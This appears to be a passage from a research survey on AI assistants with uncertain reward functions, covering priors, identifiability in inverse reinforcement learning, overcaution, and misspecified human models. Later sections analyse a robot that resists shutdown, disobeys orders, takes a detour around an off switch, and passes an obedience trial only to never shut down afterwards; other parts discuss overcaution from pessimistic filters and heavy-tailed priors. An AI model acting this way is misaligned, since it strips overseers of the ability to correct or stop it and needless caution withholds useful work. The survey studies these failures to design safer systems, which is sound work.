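Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated machine with ten levers. Pulling a lever gives a random reward, but a reward above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode. With α close to 0, the pessimistic filter blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a filter that used the average probability of harm, sometimes doing better on reward or explosions and sometimes worse. The experiment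 confirms that α controls caution, but it gives a designer who wants a useful level of reward little reason to prefer the pessimistic filter to the one that uses the average.

### The good things a cautious planner misses

Suppose a robot can take a familiar path worth 2 or cross unfamiliar ground that is equally likely to be worth 20 or −5. Crossing is worth 7.5 on average, but a robot that judges each option by its worst case takes the path. If it can learn about the ground only by crossing it, it will stay uncertain and keep taking the path. Cohen and Hutter's theorem has the same drawback, because it applies to beneficial events as well as disasters. An agent pessimistic enough for the theorem to cover a new cure would be unlikely to take the decisive step towards that cure unless the mentor took it first. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories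 might fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful.

Brown and colleagues want the degree of caution to suit the task. A car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner needs little caution about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. However, if the car's candidate reward functions include a large enough loss for hitting the object, maximising their mean would make the car cautious without any special rule. And if the posterior is correct, planning by the mean gives the highest reward on average by the person's own standards, so every other rule gives up some of that average reward.

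One reason to accept this is that the people who gain from a risk may not be those who bear it. If a thousand households owned the rug robot and it could not ask, crossing would gain 4 points in about 900 of them and lose 16 in about 100. The total favours crossing, but a designer could reasonably refuse to impose that loss on the 100. Another reason is that the designer may distrust the posterior, especially its estimates for rare disasters. A risk-averse rule helps if the posterior contains the right candidate but gives it too little probability. It doesn't protect against a danger that no candidate penalises. If every candidate rated lava as highly as dirt, all four rules would let the robot drive across it.

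## How the prior sets the degree of caution

A robot that has never seen lava has only its prior to go on when it estimates how bad lava might be. In many statistical problems the choice of prior soon stops mattering, because people who start with different priors come to agree as data accumulate. This often fails for reward functions, because some differences between candidates never affect the data. For two candidates, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

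P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

If reward functions A and B make every observation equally likely, their likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of evidence changes their prior odds. This happens in Lavaland when A and B differ only in the weight on lava. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior.

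### Reward functions that behaviour cannot separate

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* restates the condition for belonging to this set: in every situation, taking another action once and then returning to the policy earns no more than following the policy throughout. Infinitely many reward functions meet this condition. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that one of them is always the reward function that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal.

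A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, since the frequency of a mistake depends on how much it loses. Even so, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that complete knowledge of such a policy leaves the reward open. Their demonstrator chooses actions by a rule much like the Boltzmann rule, with a number λ that sets how random the choices are. Let π(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s, and γ the discount factor. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the total value of being in state s:

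reward(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × [average of v over the next states]

With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, and 100 remain free. Algorithms that return a single reward function must fix those 100 values. Cao and colleagues observe that maximum-entropy methods, a widely used family, in effect take v to be constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is short-sighted.

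A person with two rooms to choose from can illustrate the problem. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the reward depends on the step the person takes:

| Step | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| hall to kitchen | 0 | −9 |
| stay in the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| kitchen to hall | 0 | 10 |

Going to the kitchen and staying there is worth 9 under both candidates. In each room, one move is also better than the other by the same amount under both, so a Boltzmann demonstrator behaves identically. *Potential shaping* produces the second column from the first. It gives each state a number (here 0 for the hall and −10 for the kitchen) and adds γ × [number of the next state] − [number of the current state] to each reward.

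The candidates no longer agree if the robot discounts future rewards differently. With a discount factor of 0.5, going to the kitchen is worth 1 under candidate A but at best −4 under candidate B. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, outside trivial environments, a reward function learnt with one discount factor need not give the best policy for another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, where behaviour still does not determine the potential shaping or the rewards of anything the demonstrator never does.

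The most complete catalogue comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assume unlimited data and a correct human model, and work out what each kind of data still leaves open:

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| the full policy of a Boltzmann demonstrator | potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
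| recorded behaviour of that demonstrator | the same, plus the reward of anything unreachable |
| comparisons of pieces of behaviour, with Boltzmann mistakes | the reward of impossible steps |
| the same comparisons without mistakes | at least the reward of impossible steps and the overall scale |

A person's comparisons between options are more informative if the person sometimes makes mistakes, because the error rate shows how strongly they prefer one option. This works only if people make mistakes in exactly the way the model of human behaviour assumes.

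### What this implies for a new environment

Much of this ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. If every remaining candidate recommends the same policy, the robot does not need to know which is correct. In a new environment, the candidates can recommend different policies. Skalse and colleagues note that if the robot can reach very different states there, the learnt reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in preferences among explanations. In a Bayesian system, the prior supplies those preferences.

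They also prove that a much smaller change can be enough. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, and behaviour reveals only that their average reward is 1. The rewards could be 1 and 1, or 101 and −99. If the first outcome has a probability of 0.6 in the new environment, the average stays at 1 for the first pair but becomes 21 for the second. If it has a probability of 0.4, the second pair averages −19. With larger numbers, the average could be anything. The theorem does not apply to simpler reward functions that ignore which outcome occurs.

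Observing the same person's preferences in more than one environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or in some cases two discount factors, determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this. But if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward. The demonstrator also has to visit the relevant states, so adding a second map without lava doesn't help determine the reward for lava.

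Something other than behaviour then has to narrow the set of candidate reward functions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes how prior knowledge can do this, either by excluding some reward functions or through a Bayesian prior. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses a prior to supply the penalty for gathering information, which matters to cautious systems. Demonstrations do not reveal this penalty when the expert already sees everything relevant and so never stops to gather information. Similarly, a household robot could not learn how much its owner dislikes being asked questions from watching the owner walk around alone.

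### How likely an objection is

Let q be the rug robot's prior probability that the owner minds. With the original numbers, including the 1 point lost by asking, the average values are

- cross: 10 − 20q
- ask, then decide: 9 − 4q
- go round: 6

The robot crosses without asking when q is below 0.0625, asks when q is between 0.0625 and 0.75, and goes round when q is above 0.75. A robot that cannot ask switches from crossing to going round when q passes 0.2.

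The thresholds also depend on the loss from asking. If asking loses c points, the robot asks when q is between c/16 and 1 − c/4. For a loss of 0.1, the range is about 0.006 to 0.975, so the robot asks when it has nearly any doubt. For a loss above 3.2, it never asks. Designers can therefore make the robot ask more often by making its questions less of a nuisance, without changing the prior.

When evidence does bear on the question, the prior determines how much of it the robot needs before it will cross without asking. Suppose that, before it has to cross, the robot sees several independent signs that the owner does not mind, each three times as likely if the owner does not mind as if the owner does. If its prior probability that the owner minds is 0.1, it needs one sign. At 0.5 it needs three, and at 0.9 it needs five. A robot that starts at 0.05 needs none and never asks, so it misses the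 answer that could have corrected it.

### How bad the unlikely candidates are

Two priors can give crossing the same average value and still lead to different behaviour. Let an objection lower the value of crossing from 10 by some penalty, and choose the penalty so that its average is always 2:

| Probability that the owner minds | Penalty | Average value of crossing | Gain from a free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
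| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 8 | 1.96 |

A robot that cannot ask crosses in all three cases. If it can ask but loses 1 point by doing so, it crosses without asking in the first case and asks in the other two. In the first case, an owner who minds still rates crossing at 6, the same as going round, so the answer would not improve the decision. As the objection becomes rarer and more severe, the answer would let the robot avoid almost all of the average penalty.

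The *tail* of the prior, where penalties are improbable but high, therefore strongly affects whether the robot asks. Suppose a designer considers a penalty of 200 absurd and caps all penalties at 20. In the last row, the gain from an answer falls to 0.01 × 16 = 0.16, and the robot crosses without asking, even though this is the case where an objection would have been most serious.

The tail of the prior is hard to estimate from data. If 1% of owners mind, a survey of 100 households has a 37% chance of finding none who do. If only 0.1% mind, the chance is 90%. Such a survey can hardly distinguish the two rates, but with a penalty of 200, the robot should ask if the rate is 1% and not if it is 0.1%.

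A heavy tail can also lead to too much caution. A candidate with a probability of one in a million and a penalty of ten million lowers the average value of crossing by 10. A robot that cannot ask will then go round every time because of a candidate that is very unlikely to be correct. The designer has to decide how quickly probabilities should fall as penalties grow, and ordinary behaviour gives little evidence about this.

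### How wide the prior is

A designer might try to make a robot safe by giving it a very wide prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a simulation of the off-switch game, where a designer programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how the value of an action varies among customers, for example from market research, and expects the robot to receive a noisy estimate from its own customer. The values and the noise both follow bell curves. The designer can make the robot less certain by programming it to assume more noise than there really is.

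Suppose customers' values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in their estimates of those values also has a standard deviation of 1. If a customer reports an estimate of 2, the correct posterior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. A robot that assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 3 instead gets a posterior with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.95. It is somewhat more uncertain, but only because it mostly ignores the customer's estimate.

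In the simulation, the robot produced the most value on average when the spread of its belief matched the true Bayesian posterior. A wider belief gave the robot more incentive to wait for the person but reduced the average value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeated the test with 1, 4 and 8 possible actions. With more actions, the designer had to give up more value for the same incentive to wait.

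A simpler case suggests why. Let the value of each action follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a rational person block any harmful proposal. The robot can propose only one action. Its average results are

| Possible actions | Robot that knows every value | Robot that knows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.40 |

The person can stop a bad proposal but cannot replace it with a better one, so a robot that knows little about the person's preferences misses out on more value as the number of options grows.

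The simulation favours the correct posterior partly because its designer knows the true distribution of customers. Real designers have to guess it. If the belief is too wide, the robot asks unnecessary questions and makes poorer suggestions, but if it is too narrow, the robot acts without permission. Where questions are easy to answer and mistakes are hard to undo, it seems reasonable to risk making the belief too wide.

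### Which units the candidates use

The prior must also put the candidate reward functions in a common unit, because their scale can be inferred from Boltzmann choices only relative to beta. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons are compatible with any positive rescaling of the reward, as are preferences between gambles.

A candidate reward function with a tiny probability can still dominate the mean if its rewards are stated in large units. Suppose the owner who minds has a prior probability of 0.001, and the designer happens to multiply all that owner's rewards by 1,000. On average, crossing is then worth about 0 and going round is worth about 12. The robot goes round even though it is 99.9% sure that the owner does not mind.

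An obvious repair is to *normalise* the candidates, for instance by rescaling each so that its best plan is worth 1 and its worst 0, but this removes information about how strong the preferences are. If the only plans are crossing and going round, an owner who does not mind gives them 1 and 0, and an owner who minds gives them 0 and 1. In the original numbers, an objection was four times as strong as the convenience, so the robot crossed only when q was below 0.2. After normalisation the two count equally, and the robot crosses whenever q is below 0.5.

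The result also depends on plans that the robot would never choose. Suppose the robot could smash a vase, which both kinds of owner rate at −90. Smashing the vase becomes the new zero. For an owner who does not mind, crossing is now worth 1 and going round 0.96. For one who does, crossing is worth about 0.83 and going round 1. The threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.19, although neither kind of owner has changed their opinion of the rug.

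A designer could instead measure everything against some shared experience, such as the annoyance of answering one question. This works if people find answering a question about equally annoying, but that is another assumption about their preferences.

The same issue affects the weights within a single reward function, where a uniform prior that looks neutral can contain a strong assumption about what matters. If a designer gives the penalty per metre of grass a uniform prior between 0 and 1, then switches to centimetres and keeps the same range, the largest possible penalty per metre rises from 1 to 100. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a proof by Neu and colleagues that the accuracy of inverse reinforcement learning depends closely on how the features are scaled.

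### Priors in common use

Ramachandran and Amir recommend different priors for different tasks. When only the range of the rewards is known, they use a uniform prior, which makes every value in the range equally likely. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian prior or a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. For tasks with a few goal states, they suggest a Beta prior that favours values near the top and bottom of the range. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists several of these options and then assumes a uniform prior.

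For an action with an average value of 1, the choice of family changes how much a rational person's free answer is worth, even if the standard deviation stays the same:

| Standard deviation | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.000002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

When the prior is narrow, only its tail includes harmful values, so the Laplace prior, which has heavy tails, gives the robot the most reason to ask. The narrow uniform priors exclude harmful values altogether, so a robot with one gains nothing by asking. When the prior is wide, harmful values are no longer confined to the tail, and the order reverses, with the uniform prior giving the most reason to ask and the Laplace prior the least.

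A prior centred on zero gives an untested feature a mean reward of zero, however wide the prior is. A robot that plans by the mean and cannot learn more will therefore treat untested lava as neutral. It will avoid the lava only if its prior puts more weight on the possibility that unfamiliar things are bad.

A simplicity-based prior tends to make the robot less cautious. It assigns lower probability to reward functions with longer descriptions, typically halving the probability for each extra bit. If a penalty for crossing the rug takes 10 extra bits to describe, the odds against it start at 1,024 to 1. The robot then asks only if the penalty is above about 1,029 points. Designers omit things partly because a complete description would be long, and this prior assigns a low probability to those things mattering.

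Algorithms with no stated prior can have an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's method for a fully known optimal policy returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim proved that five other methods, including Ng and Russell's version for recorded behaviour, also return the most probable reward function, four under a uniform prior and one under a Gaussian prior.

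Estimating how competent a person is may be easier than estimating which reward functions are likely. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) therefore starts with a prior on how close the demonstrated policy is to optimal and uses it to derive a distribution over reward functions. The paper also connects several tasks through a shared prior, so demonstrations of one task can inform the starting point for another.

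A prior could also come from data about many people. If 10% of households object to robots on their rugs, 0.1 is a sensible prior probability that a new household will object. But the data have to preserve disagreement between households. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the usual approach in language-model training, which fits one reward function to the comparisons of a whole population. If 90% of households prefer crossing the rug to going round it, the standard model scores crossing about 2.2 higher. We cannot tell from this difference whether households disagree or each is slightly unsure, or how strongly the minority objects. A language model could also propose preferences and their probabilities, since its training text includes many descriptions of what people dislike. Those probabilities would need to be calibrated against real people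 before a robot relied on them.

### Experiments that change the prior

Choi and Kim measured how much a correct prior helps. They divided simulated grids into regions and drew a reward weight for each region from a Gaussian distribution. The learner saw 10 demonstrations of 50 steps and used either a uniform prior or the true Gaussian one. The results for the most probable reward function on a grid of 24 by 24 squares were

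| Number of weights | Error in weights, uniform | Error in weights, Gaussian | Value lost, uniform | Value lost, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |

The correct prior reduced the error in the weights by more than 80% in every row. Its effect on the robot's performance was much less consistent, and it made performance slightly worse in the first row. When the learner planned with the posterior mean instead, the correct prior improved performance in two of the four settings and worsened it in the other two. This fits the identifiability results, since a robot can misjudge many weights and still act well in the environment where it learnt them. Choi and Kim did not test the learnt rewards in a different environment, where more accurate weights should matter more.

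They also give an example in which planning with the posterior mean reward leads a robot to contradict the behaviour it observed. Five states form a chain, with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The expert always heads right. The robot knows the middle rewards are zero and has bell-shaped priors for the two ends, centred on their true values. If it starts at the left end, it stays there. With a uniform prior, it also turns back from the second state. Planning with the most probable reward function gives the expert's policy under both priors.

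Choi and Kim conclude that the most probable reward function is the better estimate. However, their "correct" prior is less informative than it seems. Its bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, while the rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Within that range, the prior averages are about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right, so the robot starts with almost no information about which end is better. The rug robot would also cross without asking if it kept only the most probable candidate reward function, even if an owner who minds rated crossing at −1,000.

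A prior can also encode that some states have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir tested this in simulated adventure games, where an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon and avoids guards and traps. They described each state by the agent's position and by facts such as whether it has a key or a door is locked. States that differ in only one fact often have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. With a prior that included this similarity, they recovered the rewards significantly better than with uniform or Gaussian priors that treated every state separately.

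A prior that correlates reward weights lets evidence about familiar states change beliefs about unfamiliar ones. Suppose the weights on grass and lava each have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If the robot learns that the weight on grass is −1, its estimate for lava falls to −0.8 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.6. The robot then has a reason to avoid lava even if it plans using only the mean. But if the prior instead gives lava and the target a correlation of 0.8, and the robot learns that the target's weight is 1, it becomes more confident that lava is good without ever having seen any, because its estimate for lava rises to 0.8 and the standard deviation again shrinks to 0.6.

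## When the prior or the model of the person is wrong

A robot whose prior wrongly links lava to the target can still correct this belief when it sees someone avoid lava. It cannot recover if its prior gives the true reward function a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, which therefore stays at zero whatever the robot observes. The robot then has to explain the person's behaviour with the other candidate reward functions, so it learns a false one.

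Suppose the rug robot works at night and its owner says "stop" because the noise of its wheels bothers them. The owner does not care about the rug, but the robot considers only whether the owner minds it crossing the rug. It assumes that an owner who minds says "stop" 90% of the time when it crosses, and that otherwise people say "stop" by mistake 5% of the time. A second robot also gives a probability of 0.01 to an owner who dislikes noise and says "stop" 90% of the time at night, wherever the robot is.

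| Evidence, all at night | First robot: owner minds the rug | Second robot: owner minds the rug | Second robot: owner minds noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| two stops on the rug | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| two more stops on bare boards | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The last two stops leave the first robot's beliefs unchanged, because a stop on bare boards is an equally unlikely mistake under both of its candidates. It is now so sure about the rug that, with the payoffs used earlier, it goes round without asking. It makes as much noise as before and also takes the long way during the day. A prior probability of 1% was enough for the second robot to find the right explanation.

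More data does not generally solve this problem. When the truth is not among the candidates, the posterior usually settles on the candidate whose predictions come closest to the person's behaviour, even if none comes very close. The robot then has little uncertainty left, so it has little reason to ask the person.

### A sign error and an off switch

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey examines whether an uncertain robot will still accept shutdown when its prior or model is wrong. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52 × theta. Theta is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers wrote a plus instead of the minus, and the robot does not know that this mistake is possible.

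| | theta = 0 | theta = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| safe action | 1 | 1 |
| risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| risky action, value with the sign error | 2 | 54 |

A robot with the error prefers the risky action whatever theta is, so it ignores an order to take the safe one. The order does not change the robot's beliefs about theta either, since by the robot's calculation the order would be a mistake under both values. In 5% of cases, theta is 1 and the error is present. Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

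Carey then adds a shutdown button that the person can use after the robot has chosen the risky action but before it does any damage. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, the button makes no difference. The faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54, so it carries on whatever its posterior is.

Hard-coding the robot to shut down on command helps, because the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. A working robot yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

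This protection fails if the robot can reach the same result by a path that avoids the button. The faulty robot expects people to order a shutdown by mistake now and then, so it takes the detour and again loses 50 in 5% of cases. Carey considers two repairs. The first gives the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down, but it then shuts down even when it is working properly, and the game is worth nothing. The second gives it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The robot is then indifferent between the two, so a tiny difference decides what it does. The faulty robot allows the shutdown if the detour loses it 0.01 and takes the detour if it gains 0.01.

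Carey chose these numbers to illustrate the problem, and a bug that makes a catastrophe look like the best outcome is close to the worst possible. The games don't measure how often real systems would contain such a bug. They do show that the off-switch theorem protects people only when the robot's posterior is correct, but people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove or bypass it, and thinks it is feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game.

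### When disobedience pays

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study orders more generally. In each round of their model, the person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. A robot that maximises mean reward under a correct posterior never does worse on average than one that always obeys, because obeying is one of its options. It does strictly better overall if the person sometimes makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when the ordered action is best. It eventually gains more from disobeying an erratic person than a careful one, but it learns more slowly from the erratic person, whose orders are noisier evidence.

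The proof requires the prior to give the true theta a probability above zero. If it does not, the robot may refuse sensible orders indefinitely. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, and every candidate reward function is a weighted sum of the features. Then the middle action is never strictly best. A person who likes moderate amounts of both features may keep ordering it, but the robot will prefer one of the extremes.

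Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that had the wrong set of features, with 10 possible actions and a reward that normally depended on 10 features. The robot used no prior and acted on its *maximum likelihood estimate*, the theta that makes the orders so far most probable. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When it had extra features that the person did not care about, it obeyed more than it would have with the right ones, and it still reached the largest possible gain in the end. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

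The simpler estimate is also more robust to a wrong beta. Changing beta rescales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Using the posterior mean is the best decision rule when the model is correct, but a wrong beta may change the robot's actions under that rule, because beta determines how quickly the evidence outweighs the prior.

Milli and colleagues use another property of this estimate to detect missing features. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, since some theta usually makes that order best. In their approach, which they call *policy mixing*, the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and calculates, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it would often have refused, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. Otherwise,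 it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, policy mixing improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

Carey describes an error that this check would not catch. A robot might represent a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial period, the person keeps ordering the good one, and the robot predicts every order correctly. After the trial, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the check and then never shuts down.

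### Noticing that no candidate fits

Most methods fix beta, the number that describes how reliably people choose good actions. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) instead have the robot infer beta together with theta, the parameters of the person's reward function. If some candidate theta explains what the person did, the posterior favours that candidate and a high beta. If none does, the behaviour looks almost random under every candidate, so the posterior favours a low beta. With beta near zero, all candidates make the behaviour about equally likely, so the robot's beliefs about theta stay close to its prior rather than shifting towards a wrong candidate.

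They tested this on a robot arm with seven joints that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate reward functions combined three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct candidate with a high beta. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, the posterior was spread over all the candidates at the lowest values of beta.

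The method did less well when a wrong candidate happened to fit. From a different starting position, some movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the objective was to avoid the laptop. The right candidate could also fit badly. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the feature rewarded lowering it immediately. A single demonstration then gave an unclear result, though all 12 together identified the correct candidate.

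In a further study by Bobu and colleagues, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it while it was moving, once with a robot that estimated beta and once with a robot that assumed every correction made sense. In the two tasks where the correction concerned a feature the robot did not have, the robot that estimated beta ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference in the other two tasks. Participants also reported that the robot that estimated beta changed fewer things they had not meant to change, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

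When a robot cannot explain a correction, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask if it is working jointly with a person. If it receives only occasional corrections, it might ignore this one and carry on. Milli and colleagues would have the robot become more obedient when its model fits badly. Greater obedience seems safer, because the person may be pushing the robot away from a danger that its model leaves out.

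Any such test becomes less sensitive as the set of candidates grows, because a rich enough set contains an explanation for almost any single action. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the robot needs many varied examples. They also acknowledge that a low beta cannot show whether the candidates or the human model is wrong.

### Options the person never considered

A robot can draw false conclusions even when the true reward function is among its candidates. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. They never notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

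The *choice set* is the set of options the person is choosing from. In their experiments, a simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, always picking the best route in the person's own choice set. The robot started with a uniform prior that included the true reward function, but it assumed a different choice set. Freedman and colleagues compared the reward it earned with that of a robot that knew the correct set. They ran 24 cases of each kind of error:

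| Robot's assumed choice set | Who has the best option | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| smaller than the person's | both | 0.04 |
| larger than the person's | both | −0.04 |
| partly overlapping | both | −0.001 |
| larger than the person's | only the robot's set | 0.23 |
| partly overlapping | only the robot's set | 2.06 |

A negative number means the mistaken robot did slightly better. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. A few extreme cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7, produced the high average in the last row.

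In one example of this kind, the person could choose only between two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person had a different set of options, in which every alternative to the chosen route was shorter and crossed less lava. The person's choice therefore looked like the worst available, and the robot wrongly inferred that they wanted long routes and lava, when they wanted the opposite.

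Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average loss is zero when two conditions hold. The person must make the same choice from either set, and the set they actually choose from and the set the robot assumes must be just as likely to occur in reverse. Each harmful mismatch is then offset by a helpful one. Real errors are unlikely to be so balanced. When the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end", the robot's loss was 0.67.

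They suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, which makes the disastrous kind of error less likely. The peanut example shows the drawback, because the robot goes wrong by including a packet that the shopper never saw. On these figures, a set that is too large leads to small losses, which seem worth accepting to avoid a rare but very large one.

### Preferences and irrationality

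The robot might also be able to learn the human model from data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming rationality can lead to worse conclusions than learning nothing and keeping the prior. But if the robot models the irrationality correctly, the particular mistakes people make give it extra information about their reward function.

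Both approaches require someone to specify in advance which kinds of bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a system could do without such assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R plus a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The system observes only the behaviour, p(R).

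Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner, or way of turning goals into actions, that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose an owner says "stop" whenever the robot approaches the rug. They may want the robot to stay off it, or they may want it to cross and always say the opposite of what they mean. The ambiguity described in the previous section arises even with a correct human model, but observing people in more environments can reduce it. When the human model is unknown, even knowing what the person would do in every situation is not enough to identify what they want.

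Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
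- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets the negative of that reward, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any program for a planner and a reward function becomes a program for the behaviour if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The shortest explanation therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of that description plus a few extra instructions, so it is almost as short as the shortest explanation.

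A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour probably needs more information than an absurd one. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are irrational differ between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to another, which suggests that behaviour alone does not determine the answer. If the sensible explanation is 20 bits longer than an absurd one, the simplicity-based prior described earlier makes it about a million times less likely.

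Simplicity also cannot distinguish the true explanation from one in which the reward function and the planner both have their signs reversed. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the program for the reversed one is hardly longer. If a robot gives these two explanations equal probability and considers no others, every plan has a mean reward of zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

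The claim about opposites follows from the definitions, provided that the programming language can express a reversal briefly. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, and it may be wrong, because the shortest way to describe human behaviour may be to describe human desires and human reasoning and then combine them. The absurd explanations would then contain the sensible one, and a search for short programs might find the sensible one first. But this objection assumes that something like a reward function drives behaviour, and the brain may not separate desires from reasoning so neatly. Even if it does, the reversed explanation is still just as short.

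Another objection is that any scientific theory has an equally odd counterpart in which two reversals cancel out. This rarely matters in physics, because both versions make the same predictions and the theory's purpose is prediction. *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that we can also attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them. A robot that acts on the reward function alone will behave very differently depending on which version it picks.

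Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting the time a program takes to run does not rule out the first absurd explanation, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function or the planner separately does not help either, because in each absurd explanation one of the two is trivial.

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that preferences can be inferred with the help of a few *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity. People must share some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Evidence about how someone thinks could also help. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and call because his manner makes her believe he has the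 better cards. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer who could see the steps of her reasoning, and knew what each one meant, could tell which is true.

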